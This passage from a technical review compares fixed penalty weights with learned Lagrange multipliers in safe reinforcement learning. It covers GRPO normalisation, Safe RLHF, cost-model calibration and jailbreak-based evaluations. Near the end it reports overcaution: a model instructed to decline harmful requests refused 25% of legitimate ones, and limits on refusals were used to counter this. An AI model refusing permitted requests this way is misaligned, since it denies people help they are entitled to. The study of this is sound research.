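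### Fixed and learned weights in a power plant

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) compares a learned multiplier with five fixed weights in a simulated nuclear plant. The agent adjusts the plant's power to follow demand while keeping two temperatures in the secondary cooling circuit within limits. The score below is the reward minus the number of violations, so a value closer to zero is better.

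| Weight on violations | Score | Time in violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1,600 | 36.98% |
| 0.2 | −746 | 9.23% |
| 0.3 | −262 | 0.39% |
| 0.4 | −258 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | −273 | 0.49% |
| Learned | −252 | 0.15% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that learning the multiplier gives distinctly better results and removes the need for manual tuning. The conclusion about tuning has more support, since one learned run did at least as well as the best of five fixed weights. The learned multiplier's lead over a fixed weight of 0.4 is small, and they report neither error bars nor the number of training runs per setting. Time in violation rose from 0.33% to 0.49% when the fixed weight rose from 0.4 to 0.5, although a heavier penalty should reduce violations. Chance variation may therefore be about as large as the learned multiplier's lead.

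The tuning was also uneven. The learned version had a separate multiplier for each temperature limit, while each fixed version seems to have used one value for both. Sun and colleagues chose the type of network by comparing two agents with learned multipliers on test episodes, then used the better agent's score in the comparison with fixed weights.

Their multipliers can rise but never fall, which prevents oscillation but makes the final policy depend on the dual step size. In the workshop, a first update with a step size of 4 would raise λ from 0 to 3. It would then stay at 3, and the collision rate would be 0.11 instead of 0.25. A poorly chosen step size would therefore do the same harm as a poorly chosen fixed weight.

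### The policy's learning rate

Every method also needs a learning rate for the policy, and the best value can depend on the weight on the cost. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simulated car and a multiplier held fixed. A policy learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 at λ = 1, but 0.0003 worked better at λ = 5.

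Their explanation starts from how quickly the gradients change as the policy's parameters move. If L_R bounds this rate for the reward and L_C for the cost, the bound for the Lagrangian is

L(λ) = L_R + λ·L_C

A larger λ can make the gradient change faster, so a step size that worked before may overshoot. Chen and colleagues derive two learning rates that minimise bounds on the policy's error after an update, one equal to 1/(2L(λ)) and the other inversely proportional to L(λ)². The derivation assumes that the Lagrangian is strongly convex, which they acknowledge is generally untrue in reinforcement learning.

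Estimating these bounds takes a lot of computation, so the practical version uses hand-chosen constants. The first rule becomes H₁/(λ + H₂). With H₁ = 0.001 and H₂ = 3, the learning rate is 0.00033 at λ = 0 and 0.000125 at λ = 5. In plain gradient descent, dividing the objective by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues do, has the same effect as setting H₂ to 1.

Chen and colleagues compared both adaptive rules with four constant learning rates on four tasks, using a PID-controlled multiplier. The adaptive rules beat every constant rate on two tasks and matched the best one on the other two. Chen and colleagues then multiplied the constant rate and the numerators of both rules by each of eight factors from 0.2 to 4 on one task.

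| Learning rate | Mean return across scales | Standard deviation across scales | Scales with mean cost within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 514 | 41 | 5 of 8 |
| Inverse-linear | 529 | 16 | 4 of 8 |
| Inverse-quadratic | 531 | 15 | 5 of 8 |

The adaptive rules therefore made the return less sensitive to tuning, but they did not meet the limit more often. They also replace one setting with two, making five in total with the PID gains. Chen and colleagues used the same constants in all four tasks of the main comparison, which suggests the extra setting need not add much work.

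The study that ran the frozen-multiplier test did not compare learned multipliers with tuned fixed penalties, but the test matters for any study that does. If the best learning rate changes with the penalty coefficient, sweeping coefficients at a single learning rate will make some of them look worse than they are.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

A fair comparison gives each method a similar number of training runs and chooses its settings by the same rule. Spoor and colleagues' 2,480-run study gave the fixed weights 250 runs per task but tried only one PID setting. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) instead puts the fixed penalty at a disadvantage, although each method had 30 runs. Agents that had to collect data and reach a final position needed 18 steps with a Lagrangian penalty, 28 with no penalty and 106 with one large fixed penalty. The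 fixed penalty was probably much too large, since agents did better with none, and repeating the runs could not correct that.

*OSIL* (2026), which trains agents from recorded behaviour, tunes the two methods more evenly. On a circling task, it compares a fixed coefficient with an adaptive one, testing five values of each with five random seeds. The adaptive version was sensitive to its setting but consistently reached a lower cost. This is modest evidence for adapting the coefficient, because a lower cost is only an advantage if the reward doesn't fall too.

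The rule for selecting settings can also differ between methods. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) tested six sizes of fixed penalty, and a grid of cost limits and dual step sizes for the learned multiplier. It used the penalty with the fewest violations, but the multiplier setting with the fewest violations among those that solved the task. The first rule can favour an agent that stays safe by doing very little. Tuning the cost limit also means that it no longer represents a requirement.

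A learned multiplier does not always remove the need to search over fixed values. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that adapt to new tasks from their recent history, without further training. The paper tests eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and selects the best one for each environment. It also uses the same sweep to set the adaptive multiplier's upper bound, which doubles as its step size.

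A fixed penalty sometimes needs no search. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a study of heating and cooling control, the fixed penalty required only a competition's scoring metric, while the learned multiplier required a threshold and a step size. After 150,000 training steps, the two methods had improved by almost the same amount (0.024 and 0.026). After 1.2 million steps, the multiplier scored 0.035 on a hidden test set and the fixed penalty scored 0.059, where lower is better. The final gap is uncertain because each method had only two runs, but the change with longer training suggests that tuning on short runs can select the wrong method.

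Searching for a weight can cause harm if the developer has to test policies in the real world. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this objection for training on recorded data, where choosing a fixed weight would typically require running policies in the environment, which the training was meant to avoid. In its drone test, policies trained with fixed weights tended either to violate the limit or to sacrifice too much reward. The proposed method learns during training which of several weights to use, though the developer still supplies those weights. In the workshop, measuring a collision rate near 0.25 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 1,900 test runs, so testing each weight near the limit would cause about 470 collisions.

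## What happens when the scale of the reward changes

A developer tunes a weight or step size for rewards of a particular size, and that size can change for ordinary reasons. A reward model retrained on new human comparisons may spread its scores over a wider range. A different mix of tasks can have the same effect. Among the eight tasks that Spoor and colleagues measured, returns reached the tens for navigation and the thousands for running. Rewards can also grow within a single run as the policy improves, which changes the right multiplier.

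### The workshop with rescaled rewards

Suppose the workshop changes its units of reward, which multiplies every reward by ρ. The best return at collision rate c becomes 2ρ√c. The best permitted policy still has a collision rate of 0.25, but the slope of the frontier there is now 2ρ. So λ* rises to 20 if ρ is 10 and falls to 0.2 if ρ is 0.1. The table shows the collision rates if the developer changes no settings.

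| Method | Setting | Reward × 0.1 | Reward × 1 | Reward × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w = 2 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Rectified penalty | κ = 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Log barrier | t = 20 | 0.0955 | 0.226 | 0.2475 |
| Strict lexicographic order | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lexicographic order with tolerance | τ = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Learned multiplier | step size 2 | never settles | 0.25 | 0.25, but slowly |

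Multiplying the reward by ρ has the same effect as dividing w or κ by ρ, or multiplying t by ρ. The weighted sum is affected most because its solution depends directly on w. The robot almost stops at the smaller reward scale and collides on every run at the larger one.

Whether this is a fault depends on why the scale changed. If each delivered part has become ten times more valuable and a collision still causes 2 units of damage, colliding on every run brings a net gain of 18, while staying at the limit brings 9.5. The weighted sum then responds correctly, and the old limit may be out of date. If only the units have changed, the robot should behave as before, so the developer has to multiply the weight by 10.

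The rectified penalty works much better when the reward shrinks than when it grows. A coefficient of 5 holds the robot at the limit until the reward has grown by a factor of 2.5, when λ* reaches 5. If the reward shrinks to a tenth of its original size, the coefficient is 25 times λ*. With exact measurements the robot still settles at the limit, but with the measurement noise from the earlier example it would settle near 0.18.

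The log barrier keeps the best policy within the limit at every scale, but the margin changes. At the smaller scale, the barrier behaves as if t were 2, and the robot earns 62% of the best permitted return. At the larger scale, the margin is 0.0025, so an ordinary gradient step or a noisy batch can easily cross the limit. The relaxed barrier with μ = 0.05 has a maximum weight of 20, which equals λ* at the larger scale. If the reward scale grew any further, the robot would exceed the limit.

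Rescaling the reward does not change a lexicographic ranking, but it can affect the algorithms that approximate one. The policy-gradient method of Skalse and colleagues follows a weighted sum of gradients at each update, so a tenfold larger reward gradient reduces the relative weight on safety to a tenth until the multiplier adjusts.

The learned multiplier λ still stops changing only when the collision rate is at the limit, but it gets there more slowly at the larger reward scale, where it must rise to 20. Near the solution, each update removes 5% of the remaining distance, compared with 50% at the original scale. The collision rate takes 56 updates to come within 0.01 of the limit, instead of 4. The total excess over the limit during training, λ*/η, rises from 1 to 10.

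At the smaller scale, the first update raises λ to 1.5, more than seven times the λ* of 0.2. The collision rate drops from 1 to 0.004 and stays below 0.04 for three rounds while λ falls. It then jumps back to almost 1, and the pattern continues irregularly. The collision rate averages 0.25 over many rounds, but the developer's final policy depends on the round when training stops.

A step size of 20 at the larger scale, or 0.2 at the smaller one, would restore the original path exactly. The right step size for a learned multiplier therefore depends on the reward's scale, as the right weight does for a fixed penalty. The step size is easier to choose, because a range of values works. With a step size of 2, the multiplier still settles until the reward has shrunk to about a quarter of its original size. With a step size of 0.2, it settles at all three scales, although it needs about 600 updates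 at the largest. Stooke and colleagues point out that with PID control, all three gains and the starting value have to grow in proportion to the reward.

### Division by 1 + λ

To keep a large multiplier from changing the policy too much in one step, Stooke and colleagues maximise

(J_R − λJ_C) / (1 + λ)

The weights on reward and cost are then 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), which add up to 1. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) had already reweighted the two terms in a similar way, to keep their combined value bounded as the multiplier grows.

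In the workshop, the weight on the cost at the solution is 0.2, 2 or 20, depending on the scale. Dividing by 1 + λ turns these into 0.17, 0.67 and 0.95, so a hundredfold range shrinks to less than sixfold. But the division changes neither the best policy for a given λ nor the value of λ*, so the entries in the table stay the same if the developer retrains the robot fully after every update. The division controls the size of the policy's steps, but the multiplier still has to reach 20 or 0.2.

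Stooke and colleagues used the division in both their baselines and their own controllers, so their results do not show how much it helps.

### The rebalanced gradient

To make the multiplier itself independent of the reward's scale, Stooke and colleagues insert a conversion factor β before the cost gradient. With u = λ/(1 + λ), the policy follows

(1 − u)·∇J_R − u·β·∇J_C, where β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

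The double bars denote a gradient's length. If the reward grows tenfold, so does β. The combined gradient becomes ten times longer but keeps its direction at any given λ, and widely used optimisers such as Adam largely ignore a gradient's overall length. At λ = 1, the reward and cost terms contribute gradients of equal length. These contributions must cancel at the constrained solution, which happens at λ = 1 whatever the units, so 1 is also a natural starting value.

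The test used the point robot's goal task, with a cost limit of 25 and rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. The controller had an integral gain of 0.001 and a proportional gain of 0.1. Without rebalancing, the learning curves differed greatly between reward scales. Multiplying the reward by 10 had the same effect as dividing both gains by 10, and λ had not reached its full value when training ended. With rebalancing, costs, returns and multipliers were nearly identical at all three scales.

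The result also held with integral control alone and on a harder task with a four-legged robot. The runs without rebalancing also confirm the theory, since gains of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 gave the same learning dynamics when the rewards were scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10 respectively.

An alternative version of β compares how far the policy would move if it followed only the reward with how far it would move if it followed only the cost. It also worked, though the curves were less uniform. Stooke and colleagues suggest that running normalisation of rewards and costs could have a similar effect, but did not test this.

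The experiment multiplied the reward by one constant for a whole run. A jump in the reward's scale during training is harder to handle, because each update keeps 90% of β's old value. After a jump, β needs about 22 steps to cover 90% of the distance to its new value. If the reward has grown, the cost gets too little weight until β catches up.

Exact rebalancing also has a side effect in the workshop example, where the robot can adjust only its collision rate. The robot speeds up whenever λ is below 1 and slows down whenever λ is above 1, whatever its current collision rate. A fixed weight therefore drives it to one extreme or the other, or leaves it where it started if the weight is exactly 1. A learned multiplier can still hold it at the limit, but the bend in the frontier no longer damps the swings. The friction in the earlier spring equation falls from 4 + K_P to K_P, so a plain multiplier,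 for which K_P is 0, would oscillate indefinitely.

In a neural network, noisy gradient estimates and the smoothing of β probably weaken this effect. Spoor and colleagues trained all their models with the rebalanced gradient, and many of their fixed weights led to intermediate costs. Rebalancing had already removed most of the scale problem, so their comparison of fixed and learned multipliers is weak evidence about what happens when the scale changes. Even with rebalancing, the best fixed weight still depended heavily on the task and the cost limit.

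### Cancellation under group normalisation

Many developers now train language models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which needs no critic. The model generates a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm scores them. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With a single reward, scale no longer matters, because multiplying every score by 10 leaves the advantages unchanged.

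A safety cost complicates this. The simplest approach gives each response the score

reward − λ × cost

and then normalises the scores. Suppose four responses to a prompt all have reward 1, and their costs are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their scores are 1, 1, 1 − λ and 1 − λ. The mean is 1 − λ/2 and the standard deviation is λ/2, so the advantages are

+1, +1, −1, −1

for every positive λ. A multiplier of 0.01 has exactly the same effect as a multiplier of 100. It makes no difference whether λ is learned or fixed, and the same would happen to a rectified penalty's coefficient or a barrier's implied multiplier. On such prompts the weight is only a switch, which is off at zero and fully on at any other value.

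(Most programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The cancellation is then approximate, and it fails when λ is about as small as that constant.)

*APR* (2026) describes the same problem with a penalty on long answers. If every response in a group is correct, they differ only in length, so normalisation cancels the penalty coefficient. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) reports that a learned safety multiplier cancels in the same way in vision-language models.

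The same problem arises when responses differ only in reward. If four responses have equal costs and rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, normalisation produces full-size advantages from the reward, however small its weight. If the responses differ only in cost in half of a batch's groups and only in reward in the other half, training weights safety and reward equally at every positive λ, so a learned multiplier cannot change the balance between them.

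*Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) discusses another kind of cancellation. When all responses to a prompt have the same constraint score, subtracting the mean removes it. The paper presents separate normalisation as the way to avoid this, but normalising a constant score on its own also removes it. Such a group contains no information about which response is safer.

### The shared denominator

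Most groups differ in both reward and cost, and λ then has some effect, though a distorted one. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, work out the weights that GRPO actually applies. Let σ_R and σ_C be the standard deviations of reward and cost within a group, and σ_S that of the combined score. Relative to separately standardised rewards and costs, the effective weights are

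σ_R/σ_S on the reward and λσ_C/σ_S on the cost

Because σ_S depends on λ, changing the multiplier changes both weights. Suppose four responses have rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 and costs 1, 1, 0, 0. At λ = 1, both effective weights are 0.71. At λ = 3, the cost's weight is 0.95 and the reward's is 0.32. Tripling the multiplier therefore raises the cost's weight by only a third and cuts the reward's weight by more than half.

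Girgis and colleagues call this shared-denominator coupling. With several constraints, raising the multiplier for one also changes the effective weights on the others. All the terms within a group share a denominator, so their ratio stays the same, but the denominator differs between groups, which changes the direction of the whole update. *Plan-R1* (2025), on vehicle route planning, similarly observes that GRPO multiplies each group's contribution by 1/σ, and warns that this can distort training when the sizes of the rewards express priorities.

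One remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The four responses with equal rewards then have advantages of ±λ/2, so the advantages depend on the multiplier again, but they also depend on the scale of the reward. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this variant with fixed reward weights while training a model to call software tools. The model learned to make correct calls as well as it did with the paper's own method, but failed to converge on the required format.

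GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them up. Constrained GRPO, the algorithm that Girgis and colleagues propose, does the same with learned multipliers:

advantage = λ_R × (standardised reward) − λ × (standardised cost)

The weights λ_R and λ add to 1, as in the earlier method of Roy and colleagues. In the four-response example, the standardised rewards are all zero, and the advantages are +λ, +λ, −λ and −λ. Multiplying the reward by 10 has no effect, because the algorithm divides by the reward's standard deviation.

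Kancheti et al. and Liu et al. then normalise the combined advantages again to keep their overall size stable. Normalising over a whole batch preserves the differences between groups, whereas doing so within each group would bring back the cancellation.

Separate normalisation also changes what the multiplier means. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that it does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. In a group of 16 responses, a violation has a standardised cost of 1 if half the responses commit it, but 3.9 if only one does. The penalty for each violation therefore grows as violations become rarer. A fixed weight cannot compensate for this as a learned multiplier can. A developer who knows that a violation causes 4 units of damage can no longer use 4 as the weight.

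### Constrained GRPO in three experiments

Girgis and colleagues compared the two orders of normalisation, first in a small grid. The agent had to reach a random goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run below 10%. Lava covered 20% of the squares, and each cost had a limit of 1%. With combined scores, both costs fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. With separate normalisation, the costs rose towards their limits, and results varied less across the five seeds.

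The combined version was safe but overcautious. With the battery limit raised to 10%, its agent often failed to reach the goal. A likely reason is that the agent earned a reward only there. If no episode in a group reaches the goal, all the rewards are equal, and even a tiny multiplier has its full effect.

Tests with fixed weights support this explanation. With combined scores, even the smallest nonzero lava weight tested, 0.01, reduced lava visits almost to their minimum. With separate normalisation, visits fell gradually as the weight rose and the agent reached its goal more often, so the remedy also helps when weights are fixed.

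The second experiment used a vision-language model with three billion parameters to plan a car's path. The constraints required the car to avoid causing collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each 99% of the time. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is zero for any scene in which the car breaks a basic rule that the human driver followed. The table gives results on 450 real scenes, except for the last column, which gives the score on 5,462 synthetic scenes.

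| Method | No collision caused | Stays on drivable area | Score, real | Score, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Fixed weights, combined | 88.7% | 64.3% | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Fixed weights, separate | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Learned multipliers, combined | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Learned multipliers, separate | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
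| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

With combined scores, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the main reward fell almost to zero. Yet the car kept making faster progress along its route, which the main reward encourages, and never met the drivable-area target during training. This is probably due to the reverse cancellation, since the main reward still had full-size advantages in groups where all 16 planned paths stayed on the road or all left it. With separate normalisation, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, while progress decreased along with the weight on the main reward.

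Learned multipliers did much better than fixed weights under both kinds of normalisation. However, Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of fixed weights, and both left the model worse than before reinforcement learning. The fixed weights in the table put 80% of the weight on the drivable area, and better choices may exist. The published scores have no error bars. PPO-Lagrangian caused the fewest collisions and had the highest score on the synthetic scenes. Its critic was a second model of the same size.

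In the third experiment, language models of three sizes solved school mathematics problems. The main reward was for short answers, and the constraints covered correctness, format and whether the answer was an integer. A wrong answer therefore stood in for a safety cost. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the average length in brackets.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
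|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO (separate, fixed weights) | 62.9% (297) | 77.0% (330) | 76.8% (127) |
| Learned multipliers, combined | 64.0% (247) | 75.1% (335) | 73.1% (120) |
| Learned multipliers, separate | 71.2% (293) | 80.2% (350) | 88.7% (257) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% (347) | 64.2% (753) | 89.1% (328) |

Separate normalisation raised correctness by 5 to 16 percentage points compared with combined scores. With the largest model, the combined version cut length by more than half but got many more answers wrong. Girgis and colleagues report that the models met the correctness targets of 75%, 90% and 95% on the training problems, but all fell short on the test problems.

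PPO-Lagrangian did about as well as Constrained GRPO with the largest model but much worse with the mid-sized one, where only 76% of its answers had the right format. That suggests its training went badly at that size. The comparison between separate and combined normalisation is more reliable, because the two versions differ only in the order of the steps.

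## Experience with language models

A program can count collisions in a simulator, but deciding whether a language model's answer helps someone commit fraud takes judgement, and training needs more such judgements than people can make. Developers therefore train a second model to score harm and use its score as the safety cost. Experiments on language models test this scorer together with the method that sets the weight on its score, which makes it easy to credit one with the other's success.

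### Safe RLHF and seven fixed weights

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe their method as the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. They started from Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe or unsafe. They also ranked answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

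The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. It gives each answer y a score R(y), and the predicted probability that people prefer y to y′ is

σ(R(y) − R(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The cost model applies the same formula to harmfulness and adds a term for the safety labels. This term treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary zero-cost answer on the border between safe and unsafe. Unsafe answers should therefore get positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

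During training, the algorithm keeps a moving average of the cost and updates the logarithm of the multiplier:

ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(J_C − d)

The logarithm keeps λ above zero, but it also makes small multipliers slow to change, because each update moves λ by about αλ²(J_C − d). With α = 0.01 and a cost 2 units above the limit, λ rises from 1 to 1.02, but from 0.1 it rises only to 0.1002. If λ has fallen during a long safe period, the model could therefore break the limit for some time before λ recovers.

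Dai and colleagues also trained models on weighted sums, with weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, to test whether the multiplier helps. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and harmlessness. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the improvements were smaller than with the learned multiplier. They plot these win rates without listing the values.

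The comparison favours the learned multiplier, but the grid is coarse, with nothing between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the runs may also have differed in the relative weight of this penalty. Safe RLHF divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues do, and splits the drift penalty between reward and cost, so the penalty's weight stays the same as λ changes. The published formula for the fixed-weight runs doesn't include this division. If the runs followed it, the drift penalty at a weight of 100 had only a hundredth of the influence, relative to the cost, that it had at a weight of 1. Part of the damage at high weights may then have come from the model drifting too far.

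The project's best-known result is that the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for the model after three rounds of training. Each round also used newly trained reward and cost models, and from the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts on which it failed. The drop therefore does not show how much the multiplier contributed.

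Separate labels also made the crowdworkers more consistent. They agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. This supports scoring helpfulness and safety separately, which a developer can also do with a fixed weight.

### A fixed penalty compared with Safe RLHF

Pandit and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They replace the multiplier with a fixed rectified penalty, and the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. Human evaluators compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, including some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

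| Quality | Fixed penalty preferred | Safe RLHF preferred | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 602 | 503 | 67 |
| Harmlessness | 677 | 455 | 40 |

The fixed-penalty model does better on both, but the models being compared differ in both cost model and training objective. To separate the two effects, Pandit and colleagues ran a further experiment, training a model with each combination. Evaluators judged the models' answers to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreaks. WildGuard, a safety classifier from another research group, scored the same answers.

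| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful | Safe (WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | learned multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed rectified penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New classifier | learned multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New classifier | fixed rectified penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The fixed penalty raised the share of safe answers by 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and 20.5 with the new one. With 200 prompts, the standard error of the first difference is about 5 points, so chance could explain some of that gain but could hardly explain the second. On prompts that Pandit and colleagues collected themselves, the gains were 6.3 and 18.3 points. The new cost model helped under both objectives, so neither the penalty nor the new cost model alone explains the result.

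This is direct evidence that a fixed rectified penalty can beat a learned multiplier in a language model, but weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned multiplier. The new classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, while the original cost model's scores are unbounded. Violations are therefore smaller with the classifier, so a step size that suits the original scores could be too small for the new ones.

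The test of the penalty coefficient is also hard to reconcile with the theory of exact penalties. When the coefficient varied between 3 and 10, nearly half of the unsafe answers to jailbreaks dropped below the harm threshold of 0.5, but many others stayed above it. The fixed coefficient of 30 made every answer score as safe, but it also made the model much less helpful. With an exact penalty, raising a coefficient that is already large enough should not make the model less helpful, so training with 30 seems to have pushed harm far below the limit. Pandit and colleagues list 20 as the coefficient for their training runs, which the test did not include.

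The listed settings may explain this. They give the threshold as −0.4 and −0.5, although the classifier's scores cannot be negative. If the code used those values as limits, every batch broke the limit, the penalty never switched off, and the method was a weighted sum with a weight of 20. The minus sign may instead mark a constant added to the cost, as in Safe RLHF's notation. The limit was then 0.4 or 0.5, and measurement noise in small batches could still have pushed the model below it.

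The two groups also report very different accuracies for the original kind of cost model. Pandit and colleagues tested one on 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF data. It detected all 534 unsafe answers but classified 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe, for an accuracy of 57.8%. Dai and colleagues report accuracies between 84.5% and 95.6% for their cost models. The tests probably differed in the model, the data or the threshold between safe and unsafe. The position of that threshold matters a great deal for methods that enforce a limit, but little for those that only rank answers.

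### Why a constraint needs a calibrated zero

A model trained only on comparisons learns differences between scores. Suppose three answers have costs of −3, −1 and 2. Adding 5 to each gives 2, 4 and 7 but does not change the ranking or the predicted probability of any human preference, so we cannot tell from the comparisons which set of scores is right.

If the limit is zero, however, the two sets move a learned multiplier in opposite directions, even though the answers are the same. The first set averages −0.67, which meets the limit, so the multiplier falls. The second averages 4.33, which exceeds the limit, so the multiplier rises. With the second set, a rectified penalty would also switch on, and a log barrier would be undefined.

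The shift does not change how a weighted sum ranks policies, because it subtracts the same amount, five times the weight, from every policy's score. It also leaves a strict lexicographic order unchanged. With a learned multiplier, the developer therefore does not have to find a weight, but does need a scorer whose average score is meaningful in absolute terms.

Safe RLHF uses safety labels to set the zero point of its cost scale, which separates safe answers from unsafe ones. Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons between answers can outweigh these labels. Five answers to a prompt give five labels but ten comparisons, and a comparison between two safe answers raises the cost of the less safe one. They construct a five-answer example in which a safe answer gets a positive cost.

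When Dai and colleagues replaced the comparisons with labels, using the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with their combined model. They explain that comparisons show how an answer should improve, while labels show when the limit has been met. The result may depend on the classifier, since the one Pandit and colleagues trained worked well.

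### When the scorer's bias decides the multiplier

*Safety as a Budget* trains a two-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The limits allow the model to help with at most 10% of harmful requests and to refuse at most 10% of legitimate ones. A frozen four-billion-parameter model estimates the probability that each answer is harmful or is a refusal. The method ranks answers by a raw score and uses a calibrated version of that score to enforce the limits.

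Let b be the amount by which the scorer's average exceeds the true rate. A multiplier that settles between zero and its cap does so when the scorer's average equals the limit d, so the true rate is

d − b

The multiplier rises to its cap if the constraint threshold is lower than any rate the model can achieve, and falls to zero if the threshold is higher than the model's current rate.

In the main experiment, the harm score was almost unbiased on average (b = −0.02), but the refusal score was too high. On legitimate requests, the scorer's average refusal probability was 0.18, while the true rate was 0.02. With that bias, the model would have needed a true refusal rate of −6% to meet the 10% limit. The refusal multiplier therefore climbed to between 1.5 and 3.0, although the model rarely refused a legitimate request. The resulting pressure against refusing made the harm limit harder to meet.

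The remedy is to have a judge label a few hundred training answers, then to fit an increasing function that converts raw scores into rates. About 200 labels per question reduced both biases to around 0.01. The table shows harmful answers on 1,037 held-out adversarial prompts, averaged over three seeds. A separate language model judged the answers.

| Training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| GRPO without limits | 8.9% |
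| Limits, raw scores, multiplier preserved | 7.6% |
| Limits, calibrated scores, multiplier cancelled by group normalisation | 10.2% |
| Limits, calibrated scores, multiplier preserved | 4.8% |

Calibration did not help when normalisation cancelled the multiplier, and preserving the multiplier helped only slightly with raw scores. Doing both lowered harm in every seed. Refusals on 100 held-out legitimate requests rose from 1.3% to 4.0%, still below the limit. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests was almost as safe, with 5.0% harmful answers, but it refused 25% of the legitimate requests.

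The calibrated scores go only into the penalty and the multiplier update. The fitted function has flat steps, so answers that differ in safety can get the same calibrated score. In a separate test that also used calibrated scores in the reward, harm rose from 5.7% to 7.0%.

That test used a second scorer, Jev, a model built to output probabilities. *Safety as a Budget* also distorted Jev's scores without changing their order, by raising every probability to the power 0.3, which makes it larger, or to the power 3, which makes it smaller. The reward kept the original scores, so the distortion affected only the penalty and the multiplier update.

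| Scores used for the limit | Final harm multiplier (one run) | Harmful answers (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated, p^0.3 | 10, the cap | 7.1% |
| Original | 1.42 | 7.5% |
| Calibrated | 1.84 | 5.8% |
| Deflated, p³ | 0 | 12.2% |

All four versions of the scorer rank answers identically or nearly identically, so the results are strong evidence that the level of the scores controls the multiplier. With inflated scores, the model was slightly safer than with the original ones, but the cap on the multiplier determined the result instead of the developer's limit. With deflated scores, the limit had no effect. Without any limit, 11.0% of answers were harmful.

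The paper also compares the harm limit with fixed weights. In one run with Jev, the multiplier peaked at about 2 and ended at 1.42, and 7.6% of answers were harmful. A fixed weight of 2 gave 8.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from 7.6%. A fixed weight of 1.42 gave 12.0%, about the same as no penalty, so the multiplier's final value was a poor choice of fixed weight in this run.

These are single runs, though, and the method with a limit gave 5.1%, 7.6% and 9.8% with three different seeds, so chance may explain part of the gap between the two weights. With the four-billion-parameter scorer, a weight of 2 gave 9.7%, against 7.1% for the calibrated limit. *Safety as a Budget* concludes that a weight does not carry over from one scorer to another. But the fixed-weight run used raw scores, so the comparison does not show how a fixed weight would perform with calibrated scores.

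Calibration depends on who supplies the labels. In the main experiment, the same judge labelled the training answers and evaluated the final models. With labels from a different language model, and a version of the method that left advantages unscaled, harm was 6.6% instead of 6.1%. One person labelled 200 answers and mostly agreed with the judge. The improvement is therefore probably real, but a 10% limit still applies to harm as that judge measures it.

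### A stricter limit and a final test

Even with a well-calibrated scorer, a model can meet its limit on the training batches and exceed it on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, take two precautions against this. They train with a learned multiplier but tighten the limit to

average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ d

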